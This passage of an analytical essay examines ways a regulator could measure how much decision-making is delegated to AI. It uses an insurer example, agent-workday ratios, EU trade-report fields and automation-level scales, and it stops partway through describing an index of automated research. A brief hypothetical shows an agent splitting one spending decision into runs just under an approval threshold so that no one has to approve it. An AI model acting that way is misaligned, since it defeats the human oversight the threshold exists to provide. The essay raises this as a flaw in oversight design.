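The two measures can differ widely, as they do at the insurer. Its reviewers in stream B spend two minutes on each of 25,000 drafts, or 833 hours a year. Stream A takes no staff time, and stream C takes 20,000 hours. If the people in stream C don't use AI, employees spend 833 of their 20,833 working hours with it, or 4%. A survey of the staff would suggest that the insurer barely uses AI, although software decides 70% of its claims alone and drafts the decision on another 25%.

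If the insurer then stopped reviewing stream B, its hours of AI use would fall to zero. Hours of use can rise while people learn to work with AI and fall once they leave it to work alone, so a cap on hours could encourage the delegation it was meant to prevent.

### Agent workdays

AI companies have begun to publish a ratio of AI working time to human working time instead. OpenAI converts its AI agents' total running time into eight-hour workdays. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's November 2026 figure of 5.7 agent workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. OpenAI's mid-August figure was 3.1.

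The unit of the 5.7 figure is slightly uncertain. Pistillo and colleagues also describe it as per researcher per day, while Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives it per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. If researchers work five days a week and the calendar-day version is right, the ratio per human workday is about 8.

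eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the earlier total of agent workdays includes agents that other agents launch and agents that run side by side. A researcher who runs six agents on the same bug for eight hours has used six agent workdays, even if five of them fail and the researcher rejects the sixth one's answer.

According to Infobae, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The runtime presumably also includes the hours agents spent on the tasks they didn't complete without help. So a company might raise its ratio by giving agents harder work that they do badly.

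Speed also distorts the ratio. If faster chips let an agent finish the same job in half the time, its workdays fall by half, even though people have taken back none of the work. If the insurer's software takes two seconds per claim in stream A, it runs for about 39 hours a year, or five agent workdays, compared with about 2,600 human workdays at the company. The ratio is then about 0.002, even though the software decides 70% of the claims.

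Who decides at OpenAI is a separate question, and the company's own account suggests that it is mostly people. OpenAI says that people set the research priorities and judge the results. Infobae reports that OpenAI staff credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. These recollections are weak evidence because they come from the company's own employees, but they at least concern who had the ideas, which can't be inferred from how long an agent runs.

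*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ratio at another laboratory, where by August 2026 the agents that employees directed interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees did. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Yet Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Counting all session time would therefore record about five hours for each hour an agent was active.

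Another result from Wilmers and colleagues is more useful to a regulator than either ratio because it compares what agents produce with the time people have to check it. Even among non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. But this result can't show whether the unread output contains consequential decisions or only trivial material, such as lists of file names.

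Pistillo and colleagues expect any proportion between human and AI effort to be inflated from now on. Their example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, for which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified solution. If all the agents ran the whole time, this one problem took 110,000 eight-hour agent workdays. Adding those workdays to a laboratory's total would greatly increase its machine time without showing that AI had gained any authority over its research. Anthropic has instead tried grading its research tasks by automation level, in what it calls an R&D Automation Index.

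### Hours replaced

A better use of hours is to measure the human work that AI makes unnecessary. If a decision would take *h* hours by hand, and a person still spends *r* hours on it when AI is involved, then

hours replaced = *h* − *r*

Adding this up over all the decisions and dividing by the total hours by hand gives the share:

share of hours replaced = (total *h* − total *r*) / total *h*

The machine's speed doesn't enter the formula, and neither does the number of agents. For the insurer, the hours are as follows.

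| Stream | Hours by hand | Human hours left | Hours replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| B | 12,500 | 833 | 11,667 |
| C | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Total | 39,500 | 20,833 | 18,667 |

Stream A, the fully automated part, accounts for 70% of claims but 7,000 of 39,500 hours, or 17.7%. Adding stream B, after subtracting the 833 hours of review, raises the share to 18,667 hours, or 47.3%. By number of claims, the two streams make up 95% when every AI-drafted approval counts in full. Most of the difference comes from house fires, which are 5% of the claims but just over half the hours.

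The formula also produces an approval weight, so nobody has to choose one. A reviewer in stream B spends 2 minutes on a claim that would take 30 by hand, so AI replaces 28/30 of the work and each approval counts as 93% delegated. If reviewers took 10 minutes, the weight would fall to 67% and the insurer's share to 38.8%. It seems right that the weight would fall, because people who spend longer on a draft have more chance to form their own view of it.

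Removing the two minutes of review raises the share only from 47.3% to 49.4%, even though the claimants in stream B lose the only person who looked at their claims. Working hours can be used to measure how much labour review takes, but finding out whether the reviewer decides anything requires a different kind of test.

The formula also gives strange results when reviews are slow. If checking an AI-drafted contract takes 40 minutes and writing one without AI takes 30, the formula implies that AI has replaced minus 10 minutes of work. That is correct as a measure of labour, since using AI added 10 minutes, but it makes little sense as a measure of delegation, because AI may still have decided most of the contract's terms.

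The count also needs to include time people spend on work other than individual cases, such as maintaining software. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of Anthropic's interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. If the insurer's staff spend 3,000 hours a year maintaining its claims software, the hours replaced fall to 15,667, or 39.7%. An insurer that buys the same software from a supplier would not record those hours and would report 47.3%.

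### When the by-hand times are out of date

Time sheets can supply the human hours that remain, but not the hours the automated work would take by hand, because people no longer do that work. If software took over stream A five years ago, the figure of six minutes per claim probably dates from then. Customers may since have started sending photographs through an app, and a person with today's tools might need only two minutes. Or the staff who knew the work may have left, and their replacements would need ten.

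The table changes one time at a time and leaves the software, the claims and the reviewers exactly as they were.

| Time by hand | Fully automated | All hours replaced |
|---|---|---|
| As first given | 17.7% | 47.3% |
| Stream A takes 2 minutes instead of 6 | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Stream A takes 10 minutes instead of 6 | 26.4% | 52.8% |
| Stream B takes 15 minutes instead of 30 | 21.1% | 37.3% |
| Stream C takes 3 hours instead of 4 | 20.3% | 54.1% |

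The last row is the most worrying for a regulator. People still handle stream C, so the insurer would notice that they had become faster and update the figure. Nobody handles stream A by hand, so its old time would stay in the spreadsheet. The measured share of automated work would therefore rise as tools made people faster. Under a 50% cap, this insurer would break the law because its adjusters settled house fires more quickly.

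An insurer near the limit would also have a reason to choose time estimates that lower its share. Claiming that a stream B decision takes 15 minutes by hand lowers the share by ten percentage points, and an inspector would struggle to disprove the claim when no one has made those decisions by hand for years.

One remedy is to keep doing a little of the work by hand. Each year the insurer could draw 400 claims at random from stream A and have people decide them without seeing the software's answer. At six minutes each, that takes 40 hours. If the times have a standard deviation of six minutes, the average would be accurate to within about 0.6 minutes at the 95% confidence level. Staff who know they are being timed may work faster or slower than usual, and those who do it once a year will be out of practice. Their times would still be better evidence than a five-year-old estimate, and the insurer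 would also learn whether its staff can still decide the claims themselves.

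## Weighting decisions by money and by consequence

The working time spent on a decision is a poor guide to how much depends on it, since a judge can refuse someone bail in five minutes. A regulator who wants to measure the stakes needs to weight decisions by something that reflects them, such as the money involved or the damage a mistake would do.

If every decision counts as either delegated or not, the general formula for a delegation share becomes

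weighted share = sum of the weights of delegated decisions / sum of the weights of all decisions

The insurer's stream A is worth $14 million a year, stream B $50 million and stream C $200 million. Weighted by money, the share of decisions made by software alone is 5.3% ($14 million of $264 million). Counting AI-drafted approvals in full raises it to 24.2% ($64 million). By number of claims, the same two shares were 70% and 95%.

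Rearranging the formula shows where the gap comes from:

weighted share = share by number × (average weight of delegated decisions / average weight of all decisions)

The average claim is $2,640 and the average claim in stream A is $200, so the share by value is 70% × 200/2,640, which is again 5.3%. A firm that delegates its smallest decisions first will always look more cautious when the share is measured by value than when it is measured by number.

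### Four possible weights

Money is the easiest weight to use because the amounts are already in the accounts. Weighting by money also prevents the share from changing when one decision is split into several. If the insurer began ruling separately on the glass and the labour in each phone claim, stream A would have 140,000 decisions and the fully automated share by number would rise from 70% to 82%. The share by value would stay at 5.3%, since the same $14 million would be at stake. But many decisions have no price, such as which patient a hospital sees first.

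The number of people affected works for some of these, but it counts people twice when one decision governs others. Suppose a manager at the insurer sets the rule that the software applies to phone claims. If that decision gets a weight of 70,000, for the 70,000 people it affects, and each claim gets a weight of 1, the fully automated share drops from 70% to 41%, because the same claimants are counted both in the manager's decision and in the decisions on their claims.

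Reversibility is harder to put a number on. One way is to weight a decision by the loss that a successful appeal would not restore:

weight = loss if the decision is wrong × (1 − fraction of the loss that an appeal restores)

A family that is refused $2,000 for a broken boiler and wins its appeal three weeks later gets the money but has still spent three weeks without heating. Someone has to estimate both the money at stake and the harm that a successful appeal can't undo for every type of decision. Only 0.8% of the AI agents' tool calls in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible, so a measure restricted to irreversible actions would ignore nearly everything those agents did.

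Weighting decisions by legal effect is simpler, because a decision either changes someone's rights or obligations or it doesn't, but an eviction then counts the same as a parking fine.

### Who decided each trade

Securities trading is a good test of money as a weight because every trade has a price and European law makes firms record whether a person or a computer made the decision. Investment firms report their trades to national regulators in a format set by Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which has applied since January 2018. Field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell the instrument (Article 8, in Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*). Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade, for instance by choosing the exchange (Better Regulation's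 *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*). A companion law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), also distinguishes investment decision algorithms from order execution algorithms.

The two fields allow four combinations.

| Investment decision | Execution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A manager picks a share and a dealer chooses where to buy it |
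| Person | Algorithm | A manager picks a share and a program spreads the purchase over the day |
| Algorithm | Person | A model picks a bond and a dealer phones round for a seller |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | A program picks the share, the moment and the exchange |

A regulator can use trade reports to calculate two delegation shares, one for what to trade and one for how to trade it, and they can differ greatly. Suppose a pension fund manager decides to buy €10 million of shares and leaves a program to split the purchase into 500 trades of €20,000. All 500 reports show a human investment decision and an automated execution. Counting trades would count her one decision 500 times, while weighting by value would count it as €10 million however many trades the program made.

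Value traded is still a poor measure of what is at stake. A second program might buy €20,000 of shares and sell them again, 250 times in a day. It would trade €10 million, as much as the pension manager, but never have more than €20,000 at risk. If this program and the pension manager were the whole market, algorithms would make 50% of investment decisions by value traded and about 0.2% by money committed.

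The fields exist to help regulators catch market abuse (the regulation's recitals, reproduced by Lexaris), and they leave several gaps for anyone measuring delegation. A firm fills in field 57 only when it trades for itself or has a mandate to choose on a client's behalf. If the client places the order, the field does not identify a decision-maker, even if the client's own AI agent chose the share. When several people at the firm decide together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance (FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the British version of the rule). The firm must report either a person or an algorithm, even for a trade that software proposed and a person approved.

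The term "algorithm" also covers much more than AI. A three-line program that sells whenever a price falls by 5% gets an identifier, and so does a large neural network. But each set of code or trading strategy must have its own identifier, so a regulator could ask firms which identifiers refer to AI and recalculate the share from reports it already has.

These fields look likely to remain after the current round of simplification. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, consulted on changes to the 2017/590 standard but then proposed none (ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025)). A year later, ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) listed optional fields that supervisors should stop prioritising, but did not include field 57 or field 59. The wider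 redesign that ESMA wants could take effect in the second half of 2031 at the earliest, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

Britain is cutting its own transaction report from 65 fields to 52 (A&O Shearman's *UK FCA final rules on improving the UK transaction reporting regime*). From April 2028, British trading venues will have a new code for the decision-maker fields that shows a human decided without identifying them (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026)). That loses information about individuals, but measuring the delegation share requires knowing only that the decision-maker was human.

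Calculating a share from the reports should be feasible, because ESMA already uses them to calculate other shares of trading. ESMA (2026) analysed European equity trading from 2022 to 2025 and found that trading on exchanges' order books made up a fairly steady 75% to 80% of volume. Splitting the same volume by field 57 would give the share of investment decisions, by value, that algorithms made.

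### High-frequency trading in 2013

*High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), an older ESMA study, shows how much such a figure can depend on how it is weighted. The study measured high-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast programs to trade on their own account and hold shares only briefly. Its data covered 100 stocks from nine EU countries on 12 trading venues in May 2013, with about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages that placed, changed or cancelled orders.

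No agreed test of high-frequency trading existed, so the study used two. The first was based on the type of firm. It used websites, press articles and industry events to identify 20 of 394 groups as mainly high-frequency traders, and counted all of their activity as high-frequency trading. The second was based on speed, and counted all of a firm's trading in a stock if the fastest tenth of its order changes and cancellations in that stock took less than 100 milliseconds.

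| Share of high-frequency trading, May 2013 | By type of firm | By speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

The same month of trading therefore produces six estimates between 24% and 76%. The rearranged formula explains part of the spread. Since 30% of trades made up 24% of value, the specialist firms' average trade was worth about 80% of the average for the whole market. They also placed about three times as many orders for each trade as everyone else. Most of those orders can't have led to a trade, so counting orders gives a lot of weight to choices that had little effect on anyone's holdings.

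The difference between the two columns comes mainly from investment banks. Banks handled 61% of the value traded. The speed test classed about a third of that as high-frequency trading, while the test by type of firm excluded all of it. Bouveret and colleagues think the true figure lies between the two. A lot of banks' trading is slow work for clients, but the speed test counts it as high-frequency once a bank's fastest orders in that stock pass the threshold. The result also depends on the threshold chosen. The high-frequency share by value was 37% at 50 milliseconds and 60% at 500 milliseconds.

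The figures varied even more on individual exchanges. In Dublin, high-frequency trading was 8% by value under the first test and 87% by orders under the second. On the Spanish exchange, it was 0% by value under the first test, because no specialist firm was a direct member, and 32% under the second. Bouveret and colleagues treat the test by type of firm as a lower bound, but on Borsa Italiana it gave the higher figure, 25% against 20%. Finextra's *HFT activity accounts for 22% of EU equity volume* describes an ESMA risk report that found about 22% by value and 60% by orders in a sample of the same size.

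None of these figures measures the share of delegation across all trading. High-frequency trading is only the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, and neither test would count a program that rebalances a pension fund once a month. The figures are also 13 years old. In February 2026 ESMA told national regulators that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, an account by the law firm CMS.

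That statement uses a very broad definition. Trading is algorithmic if a program determines any one feature of an order, such as its timing, even if a person intervenes before the order goes out. A share built on this definition would probably be close to 100% for professional traders, and it would barely rise if they delegated their remaining choices too. Fields 57 and 59 would be more useful to a regulator because they separate the choice of what to buy from the choice of how to buy it.

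### People with small claims

Weighting decisions by value makes some sense in a share market, where one firm's euro is much like another's. It makes less sense for insurance claims, because one house fire at the insurer counts as much as 200 cracked phones, even though those phones belong to 200 people.

Suppose a faulty update makes the software refuse 20% of claims in stream A instead of 2%, so another 12,600 people a year lose their claims. The share by value stays at 5.3%, because the software still decides $14 million of claims and the formula counts a claim's value whether or not it is paid. A share weighted by refusals would rise from 18.9% to 70% counting only fully automated decisions, or from 86.5% to 95% with AI-drafted approvals included.

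Large claims can also outweigh changes in the small ones. If building costs pushed the average fire claim from $40,000 to $60,000, the fully automated share would fall from 5.3% to 3.8% even if people decided no more claims than before. Under a cap of 25% by value, the insurer could dismiss every reviewer in stream B and still comply, with a fully automated share of 24.2%, although software alone would then decide 95% of claims.

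The table applies several weights to the same claims. For simplicity, it assumes that every claim in a stream is of average size.

| Weight | Fully automated | With AI-drafted approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim equally | 70% | 95% |
| Money claimed | 5.3% | 24.2% |
| Money claimed, up to $1,000 a claim | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| Money claimed, up to $5,000 a claim | 15.7% | 71.9% |
| Each refusal equally | 18.9% | 86.5% |
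| Money refused | 0.6% | 20.4% |

Capping how much any one claim can count is a crude compromise between counting claims and counting dollars, and the choice of cap is arbitrary. A better weight might be the size of the claim relative to the claimant's income, since $200 is a minor annoyance to some people and a week's food to others. But insurers mostly don't know their customers' incomes, and requiring them to ask would create other problems.

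People with small claims are also less likely to get a mistake corrected. Few will spend a day appealing over $200, so a wrong refusal in stream A may well stand, while a family refused $40,000 has good reason to hire a lawyer. Weighting by money therefore puts the least weight on the refusals that claimants are least likely to challenge.

Weighting decisions by refusals misses harmful approvals, such as paying a fraudster or lending someone more than they can repay. An insurer could also lower its automated share simply by having a person press the final button whenever the software recommends a refusal.

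### Scoring the consequences

A regulator could have people score each action for risk instead of relying on money or refusals. If there are too many actions for people to read, an AI model could score them. These scores usually only rank actions, so they carry less information than weights. An action scored 3 is riskier than one scored 1, but not necessarily three times as risky.

The distinction greatly affects the formula's result. The insurer's fully automated share is 52% if streams A, B and C score 1, 2 and 3, but 9% if they score 1, 10 and 100. Both scales put the streams in the same order, and two sensible assessors could easily disagree over which to use.

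Firms could instead rate their own uses of AI by how material they are to the business, as a UK survey of financial firms asks them to. A firm knows its business better than a regulator does, but under a cap it would have a reason to rate whatever it had automated as immaterial. A use that is immaterial to the business may also matter to a customer. Stream A accounts for 5.3% of the money the insurer handles, so the insurer's board could honestly rate it as minor.

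A law can list the uses that count instead of leaving the rating to firms. In the formula, a listed use gets a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0. The EU's 2024 AI Act has such a list of high-risk uses. It includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but it leaves out trading, as CMS points out. With these weights, a decision on a €500 loan counts but a €50 million bond trade doesn't. That is defensible if the purpose is to protect individuals, but much less so if the worry is that people are losing control of the economy.

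The insurer's share is undefined on this basis. The insurer settles claims for phones and houses, which doesn't involve pricing life or health cover, so all its weights are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses could also change, because ESMA noted in its briefing that it is subject to annual review. A regulator tracking the share over time would have to recalculate old figures whenever the list changed.

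Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies set a broader test, under which AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

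Both rules were written to decide which AI systems need safeguards. Using them as weights would be a mistake, because they depend partly on how much the AI influences the outcome, which the formula already measures separately. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loan decisions, 400 based mainly on an AI score and 600 made without AI. If only "high-impact AI" decisions get a weight, the 600 human decisions drop out of the denominator and the lender's share is 100%. It would still be 100% if the lender used AI for only ten loans. To avoid this, the regulator would have to take only the subject from the list, in this case lending, and count every lending decision, whether or not AI was used.

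### Decisions that only people may make

A regulator can ask which decisions an organisation refuses to delegate at all, instead of measuring the share it delegates. Pistillo and colleagues propose a disclosure standard under which AI companies would list the decisions they reserve for people. Companies would also disclose how they make sure those people form their own judgement, and any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US standards body, to set up a task force to write the standard.

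The proposal wouldn't itself forbid any delegation. Pistillo and colleagues say it remains unclear which decisions companies commit to keeping for humans, and they suggest that policymakers draw up a general list of these decisions so that companies' reports can be compared. Their candidates include approving a costly training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, weakening oversight of AI agents, and pausing development after a risk assessment. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions as its agents do more research, but hasn't said which.

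In terms of the formula, a binding list would be a cap of 0% on a share that gives reserved decisions a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. A cap of zero is much easier to enforce than a cap of 50%. An inspector doesn't need to total the company's decisions, because a single reserved decision made by an AI agent is a breach. The company also can't dilute the breach by making thousands of extra trivial decisions.

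A list is also better at catching rare events. If a laboratory makes 10,000 research decisions a year and reserves 20 of them, an AI agent that takes over one of the 20 raises the overall share by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small to notice in a quarterly figure. The same decision would appear on the list with a name and a date, and someone would have to explain it.

But a list of reserved decisions doesn't cover the other 9,980. AI's share of those could rise from 10% to 90%, and the company could still truthfully report that people made every reserved decision. This is a serious defect for anyone who thinks people could lose influence through many small, sensible handovers, because the list omits those handovers.

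The line can also be vague. If people must approve any training run that costs more than $10 million, an agent could launch eleven runs at $9 million each and spend $99 million without asking. Weighting by money would count the full $99 million. A list can also leave out something important. Pistillo and colleagues note that a classification of AI research tasks by Epoch AI, a research organisation, includes deciding which experiment to run next and whether to commit large amounts of computing power, but not whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

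For the insurer, a plausible list might reserve every refusal above $10,000 for people. People already decide all of stream C, so the company would comply without changing anything. Its reports would show no breaches, but they would cover only 1,000 of its 7,400 refusals a year. Software would still refuse 1,400 people by itself and draft the refusals of another 5,000.

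## Grading how much of a decision the machine made

A list of reserved decisions is simple to apply when either a person or a machine clearly made each decision, but many decisions that involve AI are harder to assign. In the formula for a delegation share, *a* is how far AI made a decision, from 0 to 1, and its value for the insurer's stream B is between the two. Engineers have graded such cases on scales of automation levels since the 1970s. A regulator could use one of these scales, but it would still have to convert its grades into values of *a*.

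### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. The table paraphrases the later, more familiar version of their ten levels, and its last column shows how a delegation count could treat each level.

| Level | What the computer does | Treatment in a delegation count |
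|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Human decision |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Human decision with help |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Human decision with help |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Human decision with help |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | AI-drafted approval |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Depends on whether anyone acts on the case |
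| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Fully automated |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Fully automated |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it chooses to | Fully automated |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Fully automated |

The lower half of the scale concerns who makes the choice, while levels 7 to 10 mostly concern what people find out afterwards. Stream A is at level 8 if staff can look up a payment but aren't notified of it. Moving it to level 9 wouldn't change the outcome of any claim, but it would make a faulty update harder to spot.

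Level 6 is the difficult one to grade. Suppose the insurer let each stream B draft take effect after 24 hours unless a reviewer objected, and reviewers opened only 5,000 of the 25,000 drafts. The other 20,000 would be fully automated decisions, because nobody acted on them. But if the system recorded only objections, an inspector couldn't tell which drafts a reviewer had read and accepted and which nobody had opened.

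*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In stream C, an app might collect photographs of the fire damage, software might compute a fraud score, an adjuster might decide the claim and a payment system might send the money. Machines would do most of the work in three of the four stages, but a person would still make the choice.

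Averaging across the stages would make stream C look mostly automated. For a delegation share, it makes more sense to grade the choice alone and record the analysis separately, because a fraud score can influence the adjuster without determining the outcome of the claim.

### Scales for cars and AI agents

The levels people quote for self-driving cars come from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car is also limited to certain conditions but doesn't need a driver as backup in them, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could.

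Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the car can drive itself, not in how much it decides on a particular journey. A delegation share already reflects that difference, because journeys the car can't handle stay in the denominator as human ones. Giving a Level 4 car a lower grade as well would count the same limit twice.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. From level 1 to level 5, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the agent throughout, while an observer can only watch it and stop it in an emergency. Feng et al. treat autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent could be graded at a low level because its designer made it ask permission.

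The Human Agency Scale in Shao and colleagues' *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) rises with human involvement. At H1 the AI handles a task alone, at H3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI can't function without continuous human involvement. The study asked 1,500 US workers how much involvement they wanted in their tasks, and asked AI experts how much was feasible. Equal partnership was the workers' most common preference in about 45% of the 104 occupations. Neither set of answers measures how people currently divide work with AI, so a regulator couldn't use them directly to calculate the share of decisions delegated to it.

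Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a newer scale for AI research. O*NET's description of computer research scientists includes tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop hardware and software solutions, which could cover almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI instead listed more than sixty tasks in six categories, including specific ones such as watching a training run for faults, and rated how far current AI automates each task.

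| Level | Epoch AI's term | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example to look something up |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
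| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls these ratings "quite subjective". The task list also depends on judgement, because its compilers split a task whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. Splitting an AI-led task raises AI's share of the list, just as splitting phone claims would raise the insurer's share by number.

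### Three grades for the same approval

In stream B, AI drafts a decision and a reviewer approves it in two minutes. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the software carries out its suggestion once a person approves. It is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, because AI does most of the work and a person approves the output.

The SAE levels apply only to driving, but the insurer's review process is closest to level 2. A level 2 driver must supervise the whole journey however well the car steers, and the insurer's reviewers are likewise responsible for every draft.

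The next table shows the approval weights a regulator would get by basing each one on how far the grade lies between the bottom and top of its scale. Stream A counts in full, and stream C does not count at all.

| Scale | Stream B's grade | Position on the scale | Share by number of claims | Share by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016, by analogy | 2, from 0 to 5 | 40% | 80.0% | 12.9% |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5, from 1 to 10 | 44% | 81.1% | 13.7% |
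| Epoch AI | 4, from 0 to 5 | 80% | 90.0% | 20.5% |

The grades differ because the scales measure different things. Sheridan and Verplank's scale depends on whether the software needs permission to act, the SAE's on who must keep watch, and Epoch AI's on who does the work. Feng and colleagues would probably call the reviewer an approver (level 4 of 5), although their approver mainly steps in for risky or unusual cases.

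If reviewers began spending 20 minutes on each draft and rewriting many of them, Epoch AI's grade would probably fall to AL3 or AL2. The other two grades would stay the same because the reviewers' formal duties wouldn't have changed. Only evidence of what reviewers actually do can justify an approval weight.

### Why the average level has no fixed meaning

Like risk scores, levels only put cases in order. AL4 involves more automation than AL3, but the definitions don't make the step from AL3 to AL4 the same size as the step from AL1 to AL2. Averaging the levels treats all the steps as equal.

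The ranking of two companies can depend on that assumption. Suppose one insurer has people decide half its claims at AL0 and software decide the other half at AL5, while a second handles every claim at AL3. The first insurer's average level is 2.5 and the second's is 3, so the second looks more automated. If a regulator instead judges that AL0 means 0% delegated, AL3 means 30% and AL5 means 100%, the first insurer's share is 50% and the second's is 30%. The ranking reverses even though both methods keep the levels in the right order.

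The forum post *General capability* cautions that a measurement has to track what it was meant to measure, which in turn has to track what people care about. If both links are positive but weak, a higher score probably means more of what people care about. Claims about how much more, or how many times more, need both links to be almost exact, and a grade based on a supervisor's description of a task is nowhere near that exact.

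A safer statistic is the share of decisions at or above a chosen level *k*:

share at or above *k* = weight of decisions graded *k* or higher / weight of all decisions

This is the delegation formula with *a* set to 1 for levels *k* and above and 0 for lower levels. It uses only the order of the levels, so their spacing can't affect it.

The weakness is that the result can jump when *k* changes. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with every claim counted equally, 95% of the insurer's decisions are at level 5 or above and 70% are at level 6 or above. If stream A is at level 8, the share at level 9 or above is zero. Under a 50% cap, the regulator's choice of level therefore determines whether the insurer complies.

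The statistic also misses changes that don't cross *k*. If the people in stream C started using AI at AL3 for every house fire, the share at AL4 or above would stay at 95%. Publishing the share at or above each level avoids this. If one firm's share is higher than another's at every level, it is more automated however the levels are spaced. If the firms' order changes between levels, as it does for the two insurers above, the regulator must decide which boundary matters.

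### The case for dropping levels

Some experts think the scales are a mistake. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that the levels focus attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together. A single system can also operate at several levels at once, and these can change during a mission. A drone might fly itself while a person chooses where to point its camera, so a single grade for the drone would be misleading.

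Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, object to measuring autonomy on a single scale. They distinguish a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom to direct itself. The insurer's software might be able to settle house fire claims but lack permission to, while a worse product elsewhere might be permitted to settle claims it can't handle. They also reject the idea that a machine takes over part of a person's job and leaves the rest unchanged. A reviewer in stream B checks decisions instead of writing them, and someone good at one may be bad at the other.

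Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, replied in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) that designers must still decide which functions a machine performs and when a person takes part, and that levels help them compare those choices. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments, offers some support. With more automation, people generally did better and had less work while the system worked, but they did worse when it failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

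The critics are probably right that a level gives an engineer little guidance on how to build a system. Counting delegated decisions requires less precision, because the levels only need to be in roughly the right order to calculate the share of decisions at or above level *k*. The experiments support a rough order and suggest that a sensible *k* is the level where the machine begins to select the action. But they mostly used simulated tasks and can't establish that AL4 is twice as automated as AL2.

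### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the results of applying Epoch AI's scale to its own research, in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright. This R&D Automation Index covers the work of building AI models, and Anthropic describes it as a prototype.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model-development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 task groups, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

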